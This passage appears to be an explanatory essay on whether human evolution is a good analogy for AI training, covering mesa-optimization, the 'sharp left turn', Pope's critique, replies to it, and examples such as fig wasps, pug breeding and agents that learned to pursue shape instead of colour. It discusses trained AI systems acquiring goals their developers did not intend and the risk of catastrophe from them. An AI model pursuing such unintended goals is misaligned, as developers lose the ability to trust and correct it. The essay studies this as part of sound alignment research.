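Long before most of these experiments, researchers used human evolution to predict what training might produce. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warned that training could produce a network that itself searches for plans to achieve a goal of its own, and that this goal might lead to a high score in training but differ from what the developers wanted. The paper's precedent was evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who make plans but seldom aim to have as many descendants as possible.

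Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarizes their argument, it would have been hard to predict that people would evolve to enjoy ice cream, and it will be just as hard to predict what trained AI systems will do once they have more power. The essay objects that their arguments are not based on evidence.

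Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gave the most detailed criticism. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities after which alignment methods no longer work, and the precedent cited for it is the rapid rise of human civilization. Pope attributed that rise to a two-level process in which evolution slowly shapes brains and each brain then learns from scratch. At a conservative estimate of two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died, until culture allowed people to pass some of it on. AI training doesn't discard learning on this scale, so Pope sees no similar source of sudden progress.

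Pope also rejects the usual lesson about goals. He argues that each person's brain learns anew from its own experiences, so ancestral humans and modern people who use contraception are more like two separate training runs than like one model before and after release. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them value it directly, whereas AI systems encounter human values throughout their training data.

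Defenders of the analogy have two main replies. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* argues that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent don't change the lesson. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution once we understand its mechanism and find that it doesn't apply. It argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent.

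Pope seems right about the speed of progress, because his explanation of the human case depends on a bottleneck that AI training lacks. His argument about goals is less complete. Fig wasps that lay too many sons when laying beside another species follow a largely inherited rule, so learning during their lives cannot explain the error. The mouse that goes to the corner makes the same kind of error after gradient-based training. In both cases, a rule worked well under the conditions it was selected in and badly under others, without a second level of learning.

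*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes dogs as a better precedent than humans, because breeders, like developers, choose both the conditions and what to reward. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. This correction is fair and makes the outlook more hopeful. But breeders also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for flat faces without enough regard for the dogs' breathing.

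The same essay argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding, partly because it can build complex concepts such as human welfare into a network. It also acknowledges that a model may understand what its developers want without being motivated by it. Brown and Young's agents are a simple example of this gap. Their input included both the color and the shape of the object they had to reach, and a preference for either would have earned the reward, but training mostly taught them to pursue the shape.
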